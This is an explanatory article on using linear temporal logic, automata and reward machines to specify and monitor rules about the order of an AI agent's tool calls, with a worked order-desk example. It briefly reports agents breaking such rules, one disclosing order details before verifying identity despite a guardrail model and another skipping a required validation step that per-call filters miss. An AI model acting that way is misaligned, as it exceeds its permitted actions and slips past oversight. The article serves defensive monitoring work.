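# Linear temporal logic and reward machines for prohibitions over action sequences

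## Traces, events and rules about order

Linear temporal logic, finite automata and reward machines are formal methods for handling rules about the order of events, such as "dispense no cash before the customer enters a PIN" or "once flagged, never ship". Engineers have used temporal logic for decades to specify what hardware and software must do. More recently, researchers have applied these methods to AI agents, which are programs, usually built around a large language model, that carry out a task by calling tools such as a database, a payment system or a laboratory instrument. Linear temporal logic expresses a rule as a formula with one exact meaning, and a finite automaton tracks the agent's status under that rule after each event. A reward machine is an automaton that also outputs a number at each step, so the rule can be used to train the agent.

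### What a filter on single actions cannot do

The simplest safeguard on an agent is a filter that checks each command and its arguments separately, then allows or refuses the command. This is enough for many rules. For example, *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes from a video-processing task the requirement that the agent sample the video at six frames per second, which a filter can enforce by checking one number. The laboratory agent in *From Prompts to Protocols* (2026) follows a similarly simple rule. It runs read-only operations automatically but waits for the user's approval before every operation that changes something.

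A filter whose only input is the current command cannot enforce the rule "never ship after a flag". Such a filter is a function *f* from commands to "allow" or "refuse". In two possible histories, the agent screens the same order and then issues the command to ship it. The screening finds nothing in the first history and raises a flag in the second. The two commands are identical, including the order number and address, so *f* returns the same answer for both. If the answer is "allow", the second history breaks the rule. If it is "refuse", the filter blocks a shipment that the rule permits in the first history. A more complex *f* would have the same problem, because its input would still not include the screening result.

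The filter could look up the order's database record and block the action whenever a field there reads "flagged", and many real systems do something like this. But that field is a piece of memory that somebody had to decide the rule needs and some program has to keep up to date, so the filter's decision no longer depends on the action alone. Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) give a small physical example in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*. They connected an agent to a real chemical-analysis instrument and gave the researcher a switch that enables the agent to run it. When the agent asked to inject a sample before the researcher had turned the switch on, the software refused. After the researcher turned it on, the agent's injections ran. The switch stores the one fact about the past that the rule "no injection before authorization" depends on.

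Agents without such memory do break order rules. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from a customer-service benchmark whose policy requires the agent to confirm the user's identity before doing anything else. A customer wanted to return a camera and gave an order number. The agent immediately fetched the order details, which it should have done only after confirming the customer's identity, and disclosed them, even though a separate guardrail model was there to check its output against the policy.

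Li and colleagues work through a violation that is harder to spot. An agent processing dashcam footage estimated how the camera had moved, then passed that estimate straight to the tool that marks moving objects. The agent skipped the validation step that the specification required in between, but every call was well formed and the final output passed its format check. Li and colleagues write that "no single-call filter can see" this kind of violation.

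### Agents that buy materials and run instruments

In laboratories, the same gap has physical consequences. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, warns that an AI system in control of laboratory equipment "may combine individually permitted operations into an unsafe sequence". King proposes layered safeguards in which interlocks on the equipment limit physical motion regardless of what the AI planner instructs, machine-readable hazard models restrict chemical and biological operations, and a human explicitly authorizes anything hazardous or irreversible.

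Such agents already exist. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* describes how researchers at OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks paired a language model with a fully automated cloud laboratory, which runs experiments to order for remote users, and cut the cost per gram of making a protein by 40%. In the campaign by Liu and colleagues, the longest stretch without a message from the researcher was 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which the agent submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results. No human was checking each step during that time, so any rules about order had to be built into the software.

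Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where agents plan molecular-biology experiments and coordinate the instruments. But people built and configured the laboratory, prepared its supplies and stepped in when equipment failed. Turner notes that the published work does not show that novices could do anything dangerous with it.

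Purchasing is also moving into software. Benchling's *Direct ordering for experiments and data* announces that scientists can order gene synthesis and assay data through the company's laboratory software. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) go much further in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, proposing an economy in which AI agents and human researchers negotiate over, trade and allocate scarce laboratory resources. They describe a research plan as a sequence of interdependent tasks that agents and institutions delegate to one another. This economy is a proposal for the future, but it would need rules about order, because whether an everyday instruction such as "approve", "ship" or "run" is acceptable depends on what came before it.

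*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) holds that agents with access to laboratory equipment need safeguards on the whole system as well as on the underlying model. A rule over the agent's recorded actions is one such safeguard. Its protection is limited because operational safety is not the same as biosecurity, as Turner points out in a subtitle. A rule can ensure that screening comes before shipping, but not that the screening recognises a dangerous order.

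### Steps, traces and labels

An agent's run divides into *steps*. For an agent that uses tools, a step is usually one tool call and its result. An *event* is something that happens at a step, such as a shipment leaving. The *trace* is the recorded sequence of steps the agent has taken so far, with the events that happened at each step. It is always finite because it stops at the present.

Systems differ in what they record in a trace. Kamath and colleagues record the inputs and outputs of each tool call and the state of the tools, such as which customer owns an order. Liu and colleagues keep an ordered record of calls, arguments and results. Rules refer to these records only through *atomic propositions*, which are named yes-or-no facts about one step. For example, *ship* is true only at steps where the order ships. Given a finite set *P* of atomic propositions, each step is represented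 by the subset of *P* that is true there, and a trace of *n* steps becomes a sequence σ₁σ₂…σₙ of subsets of *P*. Two runs that yield the same sequence therefore satisfy exactly the same rules over *P*, even if they differ in other ways.

The *labelling function* is whatever decides which atomic propositions are true at each step. Rens and Raskin (2020), in *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs*, place it between two records: an interaction trace of everything the agent did and received, and an observation trace, which the labelling function extracts from it. In the simplest versions it reads one step at a time. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, let it read the entire history, and define it as

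*L* : (*I* × *O*)⁺ → 2^*P*

where *I* is the set of possible inputs to the model, *O* the set of possible outputs, (*I* × *O*)⁺ the set of non-empty sequences of input-output pairs, and 2^*P* the set of all subsets of *P*. Their reason is that a single output of a language model may give only partial evidence about whether a proposition holds. They count classifiers, unit tests, human feedback and language models themselves as possible labelling functions. For *ship*, a few lines of code that match the name of a tool will do. For "warmly greet the customer", one of their examples, a person or a model has to read the text.

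Even the easy propositions need careful definitions. If *screen* becomes true whenever the agent calls the screening tool, a call that crashes counts as a screening. The retail rule in Kamath and colleagues avoids this problem for identity checks by counting an earlier lookup only if it succeeded and returned the person who owns the order in question. Labelling functions also make mistakes, and experiments are needed to measure how many.

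### The order desk

Consider an agent that handles one purchase order. At each step exactly one of five events happens:

- *screen*: the agent runs the required check on the order and gets a result
- *flag*: the check, or a person, marks the order as suspicious
- *clear*: a reviewer looks at the order and finds it acceptable
- *ship*: the goods leave
- *report*: the agent reports the order to the responsible authority

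Actual screening law is more detailed, but five events are enough to state four rules that behave quite differently.

1. Do not ship before screening.
2. Once flagged, never ship.
3. Report every flagged order.
4. Report every flagged order within three steps.

"Within three steps" means at one of the three steps after the flag, so a flag at step 2 requires a report at step 3, 4 or 5. Rule 2 makes no exception for *clear*, so a flagged order can't ship even if a reviewer finds it acceptable. An operator who wants to release orders after review needs a different rule, such as "after a flag, do not ship until a reviewer clears the order". In conversation, "we never ship flagged orders" could mean either rule, and people at the same company may well disagree about which, but they have to choose one to write it in a formal language.

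The table applies the four rules to five short traces. "Kept" means that no breach has occurred by the end of the trace.

| Trace | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Rule 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| screen, ship | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| ship, screen | broken at step 1 | kept | kept | kept |
| screen, flag, report | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| screen, flag, clear, ship | kept | broken at step 4 | report still due | report still due |
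| screen, flag, screen, clear, screen | kept | kept | report still due | broken at step 5 |

The first and fourth traces both end in *ship*, but only the fourth breaks rule 2, which illustrates the filter's difficulty. In the second trace the agent screens the order too late to undo the violation. The last trace shows how rules 3 and 4 differ. Rule 4 is permanently broken because the deadline has passed, while rule 3 is only unfulfilled, no matter how many steps go by, because the report could always come next. Alamdari and colleagues make the same observation about the requirement that a company eventually pay every valid invoice, which the company meets whether it pays at once or months later.

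The example makes two simplifications. The order desk allows only one atomic proposition to be true at each step, though in general several can be. It also has a single order, so no rule has to specify which order it is about. Real agents handle many things at once, and validating one file does not permit the use of another, so the validation rule in Li and colleagues refers to an artifact *x*.

### Terms from reinforcement learning

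One can train an agent on a rule as well as check the agent against it. The usual framework for this training is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical feedback on its actions. The definitions below follow *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020).

At each time step the agent is in a *state* *s*, which describes its current situation, and chooses an *action* *a*. Its *policy* π(*a*|*s*) gives the probability of each action in each state. The environment then moves to a new state *s′* with probability *p*(*s′*|*s*, *a*), and the agent receives a *reward* *r*(*s*, *a*, *s′*), which is a number. The set of states *S*, the set of actions *A*, the functions *r* and *p*, and a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 together make up a *Markov decision process*. (γ may equal 1 but not 0.) The agent's goal is a policy that makes the expected value of

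*r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

as large as possible. The discount factor sets how much delay costs. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives three steps later is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73, now. With γ = 1 it keeps its full value.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that neither *p* nor *r* depends on how the agent reached the present state. A penalty for breaking rule 2 does not fit that assumption. Suppose the state is just the order form in front of the agent, and the form looks the same whether or not the order was flagged earlier. The designer wants shipping to earn −1 if the order was flagged and +1 if it was not. But *s*, *a* and *s′* are the same in both cases, so *r*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) must be the same too. The same argument applied to the filter, which gives a verdict instead of a number. A reward that depends on history is called *non-Markovian*. Rens and Raskin mention the emergency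 shutdown of a nuclear power plant, where operators must follow a specific sequence, and legal procedures that require documents in a particular order. They suggest that such tasks may be more the norm than the exception in practice.

Whether a reward depends on history depends on what the designer includes in the state. If the designer adds one bit to the order form, "flagged at some point", the penalty for rule 2 becomes an ordinary Markovian reward. The designer could instead make the agent's whole transcript the state. No reward would then depend on history, but hardly any state would occur twice, so a method that learns a separate value for each state would have almost nothing to learn from. A reward machine adds something close to the single bit. The agent's state becomes a pair, the state of the environment and the state of the machine, and Toro Icarte and colleagues show that the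 reward is Markovian with respect to that pair.

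## Writing "never B after A" in linear temporal logic

Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic (LTL) for studying computer programs in *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977). Early work applied it to concurrent programs, which run side by side and may never halt, so their correctness depends more on the sequence of their actions than on a final answer. The correctness of the agent at the order desk also depends more on the sequence of its actions.

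### The operators

An LTL formula combines atomic propositions using the connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then), and temporal operators, which refer to other steps of the trace. Every formula is true or false at each step. In the table, φ and ψ stand for any formulas.

| Formula | Name | True at step *i* when |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | atomic proposition | *p* is in σᵢ |
| X φ | next | there is a step *i*+1, and φ is true at it |
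| F φ | eventually | φ is true at step *i* or at some later step |
| G φ | always | φ is true at step *i* and at every later step |
| φ U ψ | until | ψ is true at some step *j* ≥ *i*, and φ is true at every step from *i* up to *j*−1 |
| φ W ψ | weak until | φ U ψ is true, or G φ is true |

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 1. The logic is "linear" because a formula concerns one sequence of steps, not a tree of possible futures. X and U are enough to define the other temporal operators: F φ is short for *true* U φ, and G φ is short for ¬F ¬φ.

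Both forms of "until" require φ to hold up to the first ψ, but U also requires ψ to happen. If a customer cancels an order before anyone screens it, nothing ships, so ¬*ship* W *screen* is true. But ¬*ship* U *screen* is false, because the screening never happened. Prohibitions therefore nearly always need W.

### When the trace stops

Pnueli's logic describes infinite sequences, but an agent's trace is finite. LTL on finite traces is usually called LTLf, and *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) explains how it differs from the original. The syntax is the same and the definitions look almost the same, except that a "later step" can be no later than the last step of the trace.

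Some formulas nevertheless change their meaning on finite traces. On an infinite sequence, G F *report* means that reports keep coming forever. On a finite trace, as De Giacomo and Vardi point out, it only means that the last step is a report, because there must be a report at or after every step, including the last. Other formulas become impossible to satisfy. In *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces*, De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali (2014) give an example which requires that events *a* and *b* never share a step, at least one *a* happens, every *a* has a later *b*, and every *b* has a later *a*. An infinite sequence can satisfy this by alternating between *a* and *b* forever, but on a finite trace, whichever event happens last has no later occurrence of the other.

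The difference that matters most for prohibitions is how "next" behaves at the last step. There is no next step there, so X φ is false for every φ. Even X ¬*ship* is false, although nothing ships. LTLf therefore needs a second operator, the *weak next*, written N. N φ, defined as ¬X ¬φ, is true if φ holds at the next step or if there is no next step. On infinite sequences, X and N are equivalent.

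Suppose someone writes "once flagged, never ship" as

G(*flag* → X G ¬*ship*)

which is correct on infinite sequences. On the trace "screen, flag" it is false, because X requires a step after the flag and there isn't one yet. A program that used this formula would report a violation the moment anyone flagged an order. With N in place of X, the formula is true on "screen, flag" and becomes false only if a shipment follows.

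### Six readings of one prohibition

In English, "B must not follow A" and many similar sentences can mean several things. LTL has a separate formula for each of the six readings below.

"Never B after A" means that if A happens at any step, B must not happen at any later step. N G means "at every later step", and an outer G applies the rule to every occurrence of A: G(A → N G ¬B).

The formula ¬B W A expresses the precedence rule "no B until A has happened". Unlike "never B after A", it bans B only before the first A. A may never happen, in which case B is banned throughout.

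*No B on the very next step.* Only the step immediately after A matters, so the inner G disappears: G(A → N ¬B).

*Never both, in either order.* Either A never happens or B never happens: G ¬A ∨ G ¬B.

The rule "no B after A unless C comes in between" is written G(A → (¬B W C)). After A, B must not occur until C does, and C may never occur. The outer G restarts the ban at every A, so a C lifts the ban for all earlier A's but not for later ones.

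The easiest way to forbid the whole chain A, then B, then C is to describe it and negate the description: ¬F(A ∧ X F(B ∧ X F C)). The ordinary X is correct here even on finite traces, because the chain is complete only if the later steps exist.

The next table shows the results of testing the six rules on five short traces with at most one event per step. A dash marks a step with none of the three events, and "broken at 3" means step 3 broke the rule.

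| Trace | Never B after A | No B until A | No B right after A | Never both | No B after A unless C | Never A, then B, then C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | broken at 2 | kept | broken at 2 | broken at 2 | broken at 2 | kept |
| B, A | kept | broken at 1 | kept | broken at 2 | kept | kept |
| A, C, B | broken at 3 | kept | kept | broken at 3 | kept | kept |
| A, –, B, C | broken at 3 | kept | kept | broken at 3 | broken at 3 | broken at 4 |
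| B | kept | broken at 1 | kept | kept | kept | kept |

No two columns are the same, so these five traces distinguish all six rules. An agent can get around "no B right after A" by inserting any harmless step between A and B, so that rule is a poor choice for most safety purposes.

When the danger lies in combining A and B, "never B after A" is too weak because it allows the trace "B, A". Suppose a hospital holds a file of diagnoses listed under code numbers and a key that links the code numbers to names. Publishing either one alone reveals nobody's diagnosis, but publishing both does, in either order. A rule against publishing the key after the diagnoses would still let the agent publish the key first and the diagnoses a day later. The hospital needs the rule "never both", which permanently forbids publishing either file once the other has been published.

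### The order desk's rules as formulas

The four rules of the order desk now have exact forms:

1. Do not ship before screening: ¬*ship* W *screen*
2. Once flagged, never ship: G(*flag* → N G ¬*ship*)
3. Report every flagged order: G(*flag* → F *report*)
4. Report every flagged order within three steps: G(*flag* → (N *report* ∨ N N *report* ∨ N N N *report*))

The operator who wants to release flagged orders after a review would replace rule 2 with G(*flag* → (¬*ship* W *clear*)).

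LTLf evaluates every trace as if it were complete, which can mislead for rules 3 and 4, the response rules. On the trace "screen, flag, clear, ship", the formula for rule 3 is false, even though a report could still come at step 5. This suits an auditor reading the log of a finished run, but not a program watching a live agent. During a live run, rule 3 can be unfulfilled but never broken, so it is a liveness property, unlike the other three rules.

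Rule 4 partly avoids the problem. On the same trace, the formula above is true because there is no step 5 yet, and N is true when there is no next step. Replacing every N with X makes the formula false. The two versions disagree exactly when there is no report and the deadline has not yet passed. Once three steps have passed without a report, both are false.

### Looking back instead of forward

People often put such rules the other way round: "ship only if the order has been screened". The main clause names the action and the condition concerns the past. Logicians have operators for this too. O φ ("once") is true if φ holds now or held at some earlier step. φ S ψ ("since") is true if ψ holds now or held at some earlier step, and φ has held at every step after it, up to and including the present one. With these operators the rules on shipping become:

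- Do not ship before screening: G(*ship* → O *screen*)
- Once flagged, never ship: G(*ship* → ¬O *flag*)
- No shipping after a flag unless a reviewer clears the order: G(*ship* → ¬(¬*clear* S *flag*))

The expression ¬*clear* S *flag* is true when the order has an open flag, meaning that somebody flagged the order and nobody has cleared it since. At the order desk, where one event happens at each step, these formulas give the same result as the forward-looking ones on every trace.

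The backward form suits permissions because it is checked at the moment of decision. When the agent asks to ship, a program can determine from the trace so far whether there was a screening and whether a flag is open. The end of the trace causes no trouble because the condition does not refer to a next step. Response rules such as "whenever flagged, report" refer to later steps, and rewriting them in the backward form only makes them harder to read.

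Past operators also have a computational advantage. Sapienza University of Rome's *Linear Time Logic in Finite Trances* (sic) describes a version of LTLf that has only past operators and reads the trace backward from its end. This version gives an exponential improvement over ordinary LTLf when building the automaton for a formula. Past operators do not let LTLf express new rules, though, because the definitions of O and S are first-order statements and, as De Giacomo and Vardi explain, LTLf already has the full power of first-order logic over finite sequences. A finite automaton can easily check some rules that none of these logics can express, such as the requirement that a trace have an even number of steps.

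Neither form can express that the agent *may* do something. De Giacomo and Vardi note that a linear-time logic can express that if an action happens, its precondition was true, but not that the action is possible whenever its precondition is true. Formulas describe the run that happened, so a permission has to be rewritten as a prohibition on everything outside it. For example, "cleared orders may ship" becomes "no order with an open flag ships".

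### Patterns that cover most rules

Matthew Dwyer, George Avrunin and James Corbett published a catalogue of specification patterns in 1999, after collecting 555 specifications from the literature and from practitioners. Of these, 511 (92%) fitted one of a handful of patterns, such as absence (something never happens), precedence and response. Each pattern comes with a *scope*, the part of the trace to which it applies. "Never B after A" is the absence of B with the scope "after A", and the rule with a clearance is the absence of B with the scope "after A until C". The sample came from people who were already trying to specify software for automatic checking, so it is not evidence that 92% of the rules in a law or a laboratory manual would fit.

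The catalogue inspired DECLARE, a system for describing business processes by constraints. Its user states what must and must not happen and leaves every other order of work open, where a flowchart would fix each step. DECLARE assumes that exactly one task happens at each step and that the process eventually ends. De Giacomo and colleagues list 18 of its patterns with their LTLf formulas, and several match the readings above:

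| Reading | DECLARE name | Formula in DECLARE |
|---|---|---|
| Never B after A | negation succession | G(A → ¬F B) |
| No B until A | precedence | ¬B W A |
| Never both | not coexistence | ¬(F A ∧ F B) |

The formula for negation succession does not use the "next" operator. Since F includes the current step, the formula also forbids A and B at the same step, which makes no difference when only one task can happen at a time. An engineer who uses the formula for an agent that makes several tool calls in one step should check that this same-step ban is intended.

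Under ¬*ship* W *screen*, a single screening allows any number of later shipments. DECLARE's "alternate precedence" requires a new A before each B, so every shipment would need its own screening. None of the 18 patterns matches the "unless" rule or the chain of three, and none involves more than two tasks.

Even specialists get these formulas wrong. DECLARE's "negation chain succession" means that B must not come directly after A. De Giacomo and colleagues noticed that its published formula used the strong next and so also forbade A as the last task of a process, which no description of DECLARE had mentioned. They replaced the strong next with the weak one, but their formula, G(A ≡ N ¬B), still has an equivalence sign where the description requires an implication. Read literally, the formula also requires B immediately after every step without an A.

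*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) applies the same approach to language-model agents, using a rule language for tool calls modeled on DECLARE. One of its examples, G(*search* → F *cite*), requires a later citation for every search. An engineer writes the rules directly with the tools' names and arguments, so there is no need to translate them from English.

### From English to a formula

Most rules start out in English, however, and people find it difficult to translate them into LTL. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began the research for *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) after two of them attended a robot planning talk where the speaker made a mistake while introducing LTL and nobody in the audience spotted it. They asked students and researchers to translate short English sentences. In the main student survey, 47% of the formulas were wrong. Among researchers who had used LTL before, 28%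 were wrong. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) tested people on LTLf, including attendees of a research symposium on finite-trace logics. About a third of the attendees' formulas were wrong.

The most common mistake in the 2022 surveys was leaving out an "always" (G). At the order desk, a person might write *flag* → N G ¬*ship* without the outer G, so the formula applies only to a flag at step 1. The first event for an order is normally a screening, which makes the "if" part false and the formula true, even if the agent later ships a flagged order.

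Language models are good at translating simple sentences into linear temporal logic. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) gave six models 15 requirements from real software documents, with five attempts at each, and judged the 450 formulas by hand. GPT 5.2 was right on 83% of its attempts and GPT 5-mini, the weakest, on 63%. On a requirement with a simple "until", 97% of the models' combined attempts were right.

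The worst result, 17%, was on a permission with exceptions: operators may manually override an automatic setting except under two conditions. A typical answer had the form "if neither condition holds, the override is permitted". When one of the conditions holds, the "if" part is false and the formula is true whatever the operator does, so it forbids nothing. The same mistake would turn "orders may ship unless flagged" into G(¬O *flag* → *allowed*), where *allowed* is a new proposition that places no constraint on *ship*. The rule that blocks flagged orders is G(*ship* → ¬O *flag*), with the action on the left of the arrow. This failure is worrying because many safety rules are permissions with exceptions.

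"Unless" causes a related error. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, collected 112 requirements from two aerospace systems, and GPT-4o, by now an old model, translated 49 of them correctly. It found 98.5% of the atomic propositions but often put them together wrongly. One requirement prescribed a way of calculating an angle unless the system switched to a single module or regained its GPS signal. GPT-4o treated "unless" as a plain "and not" and left out the "until". The equivalent for the order desk is

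G((*flag* ∧ ¬*clear*) → ¬*ship*)

which bans shipping only at the very step of the flag. Since the desk has one event per step, no trace could ever break it.

The reference answer in Ma and colleagues mistakenly uses the strong U, which requires the switch or the GPS signal to come eventually, though the English sentence does not. Similarly, G(*flag* → (¬*ship* U *clear*)) would be violated if a reviewer rightly refused to clear a flagged order. Half of the students in the main 2022 survey by Greenman and colleagues made the opposite mistake, reading the strong U as the weak W.

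Accuracy also falls as formulas grow. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) generated 1,475 random formulas, described each in four English versions and asked models to recover the formula. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 68%, or 69% with a few examples in the prompt, and GPT-5.5 on 63%, or 67% with examples. The structure of the formula affected accuracy much more than the length of the English sentence did. Random formulas are often stranger than anything a company would write, so these scores probably understate how well the models would do on the six templates.

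Connecting the propositions to a real system is harder. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark, VLTL-Bench, that measures this step separately. When the sentences contained placeholders such as "prop_1", a small model trained for the task translated up to 100% of them correctly. The full task also required matching phrases to items in a particular setting, such as "the glass for alcoholic beverage" to the warehouse's *wine_glass*. On the full task, the best combinations of components got between 26% and 60% right, depending on the method and the setting. Bayat and colleagues saw a similar drop with a newer model, Opus 4.7, which reached only 48% when the propositions referred to coloured regions that a robot had to visit or avoid. At the order desk, this is the step where somebody decides which tool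 call counts as *screen*.

Automatic checks on the formula catch few of these errors. Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, trained a translator on requirements from 13 domains and had a program check that each formula was neither contradictory nor trivially true. Of the translator's formulas, 86% passed, but only 28% matched the intended meaning. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) found no study with an error rate below 10% on open-ended tasks, and warns that an unsafe plan can pass a check against a wrong formula. The robot experiment of Bayat and colleagues shows how much depends on the translation, since every controller their software built from a correctly translated requirement satisfied that requirement.

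Sometimes an English sentence has two legitimate meanings. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) tested ChatGPT on five such sentences, using a relative of LTL for continuous signals. ChatGPT's main error was to apply the avoidance condition to the wrong part of the timeline. No translator can tell from the sentence alone which meaning was intended, so somebody has to ask the person who wrote the rule.

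The person checking a formula may not read LTL, so Bayat and colleagues translate each formula back into English using fixed grammatical rules and ask the user to confirm it before the robot moves. Example traces offer another check, and VLTL-Bench supplies two short ones for every formula, one that should satisfy it and one that should not. An operator who doesn't know LTL can still say whether "screen, flag, clear, ship" should be allowed, and the answer determines whether the rule should be "never ship after a flag" or "never ship after a flag unless cleared".

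## Safety and liveness properties

A monitor watching a live agent has only a finite trace to check. Informally, a safety property means that something bad never happens, and a finite trace can prove that it has been violated. A liveness property means that something good eventually happens, and no finite trace can prove a violation, however long it gets. Leslie Lamport named these two kinds of property in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977). At the order desk, "once flagged, never ship" is a safety property and "report every flagged order" is a liveness property. The distinction determines what a monitor can detect and, to a large extent, what it can prevent.

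### Bad prefixes

Alpern and Schneider (1985) define safety and liveness exactly in *Defining Liveness*. They treat a rule as the set *R* of infinite sequences that comply with it, and they make a run that ends infinite by repeating its last state forever. A trace of events can be extended similarly by adding steps without end at which nothing happens.

- *R* is a *safety property* if every infinite sequence outside *R* begins with a finite trace *u* such that no continuation of *u* is in *R*.
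- *R* is a *liveness property* if every finite trace *u* has at least one continuation in *R*.

The trace *u* in the definition of safety is called a *bad prefix*, a term from later work by Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi. For rule 2, "once flagged, never ship", the trace "screen, flag, clear, ship" is a bad prefix because no later action can change the fact that a flagged order has shipped. Every violation of a safety property happens at an identifiable step and is permanent.

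A liveness property has no bad prefixes, so a finite trace can leave rule 3 unfulfilled but cannot break it. Alpern and Schneider argue that no wider definition of liveness would make sense, because if even one finite trace had no compliant continuation, that trace would be a bad thing the rule forbids, and the rule would be at least partly a safety property.

The two kinds of rule also need different proofs. To prove before deployment that a program has a safety property, an engineer looks for an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. To prove a liveness property, the engineer typically finds a quantity that keeps falling and can't fall forever, such as the number of tasks the agent must still finish before it reports.

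### Every rule is a safety property plus a liveness property

Many rules are neither. The strong until formula ¬*ship* U *screen* requires a screening and forbids any shipment before it. A shipment at step 1 breaks it for good, so it is not a liveness property. An order that nobody ever screens or ships breaks it too, but that sequence has no bad prefix, since the screening could always come next. So it is not a safety property either. It splits into one of each:

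¬*ship* U *screen* ≡ (¬*ship* W *screen*) ∧ F *screen*

The weak until is a safety property, and "eventually screen" is a liveness property.

Alpern and Schneider proved that every rule is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof used topology, but bad prefixes are enough. For any rule *R*, the safety property *S* is the set of infinite sequences that have no bad prefix for *R*. The liveness property *L* consists of every sequence in *R* and every sequence outside *S*.

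- *S* is a safety property. A sequence outside *S* starts with a bad prefix for *R*, and every other sequence that starts the same way is outside *S* as well.
- *L* is a liveness property. If a finite trace is a bad prefix for *R*, all its continuations are outside *S* and therefore in *L*. If it is not a bad prefix, some continuation is in *R* and therefore in *L*.
- A sequence is in both *S* and *L* exactly when it is in *R*. Every sequence in *R* has no bad prefix, so it is in *S*, and it is in *L* by definition. Conversely, a sequence in *L* that is not outside *S* can only be in *R*.

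For ¬*ship* U *screen*, this construction gives ¬*ship* W *screen* as *S*. The only sequences in *S* that break the rule have no shipment and no screening, so *L* is F(*screen* ∨ *ship*). The liveness part of a rule is not unique, because F *screen* is stronger than this *L* but gives the same rule when combined with *S*. Either one works because *S* already makes every shipment wait for a screening.

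Alpern and Schneider also proved that any rule is the conjunction of two liveness properties, as long as at least two different steps are possible. For rule 2, one property is "rule 2 holds, or from some point on every step is *screen*", and the other replaces *screen* with *clear*. Each is a liveness property because any finite trace can continue with *screen* forever or with *clear* forever. No sequence can do both, so the two properties hold together exactly when rule 2 holds. A finite trace can therefore break the conjunction of two rules even if no finite trace can break either rule separately.

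This pair is artificial, but ordinary rules can conflict in a similar way. Suppose the company also promises that every order will eventually ship, F *ship*. After "screen, flag", neither that promise nor rule 2 is broken yet, but no continuation can satisfy both. At step 2, separate monitors for the two rules raise no alarm, but a monitor for their conjunction detects the conflict.

### Classifying the templates

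All six prohibitions on A, B and C are safety properties. The table lists the shortest bad prefix for each prohibition and for the two reporting rules, assuming one event per step. The last column gives the shortest trace after which the rule can no longer be violated.

| Rule | Kind | Shortest bad prefix | Safe for good after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never B after A | safety | A, B | never |
| No B until A | safety | B | A |
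| No B right after A | safety | A, B | never |
| Never both | safety | A, B or B, A | never |
| No B after A unless C | safety | A, B | never |
| Never A, then B, then C | safety | A, B, C | never |
| Report every flagged order | liveness | none | never |
| Report every flagged order within three steps | safety | a flag, then three steps without a report | never |

Rule 1 of the order desk, "do not ship before screening", has the form "no B until A", rule 2 has the form "never B after A", and the rule that lets a reviewer release flagged orders has the form "no B after A unless C". This last rule would no longer be a safety property if it used the strong until (U) instead of the weak until (W).

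Adding a deadline to rule 3 turns it from a liveness property into a safety property. Any specified number of steps has this effect, even a million. If the rule only requires reporting every flagged order "within some fixed number of steps" and doesn't specify the number, it is still a liveness property, because a larger number could always accommodate the delay so far. The same applies to an instruction to report "promptly" until somebody decides how long that is.

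Rule 4 also shows that a safety property need not be a prohibition. An agent that does nothing never violates the six prohibitions, but whether it violates rule 4 depends on what counts as a step. If only the agent's own tool calls count, an agent that stops right after a flag never reaches the third step, so the deadline never passes. If a clock adds a step every hour, the deadline passes while the agent is idle. An operator who wants a deadline to bind an idle agent therefore has to count time instead of actions.

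A rule can be a safety property without protecting anyone. "Ship every flagged order at the very next step", G(*flag* → N *ship*), is a safety property, and its shortest bad prefix is a flag followed by anything other than a shipment. The rule that permits every sequence is also a safety property, since it has no violations, and it is the only rule that is both a safety and a liveness property. Rule 1 is more sensible, but on its own it still allows "screen, flag, ship", in which the agent finds a suspicious order and sends it anyway.

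### What a monitor can conclude from a finite trace

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, define three verdicts for a monitor that has read a finite trace *u*:

- *violated*, if no infinite continuation of *u* satisfies the formula
- *satisfied*, if every infinite continuation of *u* satisfies it
- *undecided*, if some do and some don't

A trace that receives the verdict "satisfied" is a *good prefix*. Bauer and colleagues argue that having only two verdicts would mislead, because an engineer needs to know whether a rule is permanently satisfied or just unbroken so far. Their example is a program that must not start a parallel thread before it has finished initializing. If it starts a thread too early, the monitor reports a violation. If initialization finishes first, the rule is satisfied whatever happens later, and monitoring can stop. Until one of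 these happens, the verdict is "undecided".

The trace "screen, flag, report" breaks no rule of the order desk. A monitor with three verdicts returns "satisfied" only for rule 1, because the screening has happened and no later shipment can come before it. Rule 2 stays undecided however long the agent complies, because the agent could still ship the flagged order. For most prohibitions, "undecided" is the best verdict possible until the run ends.

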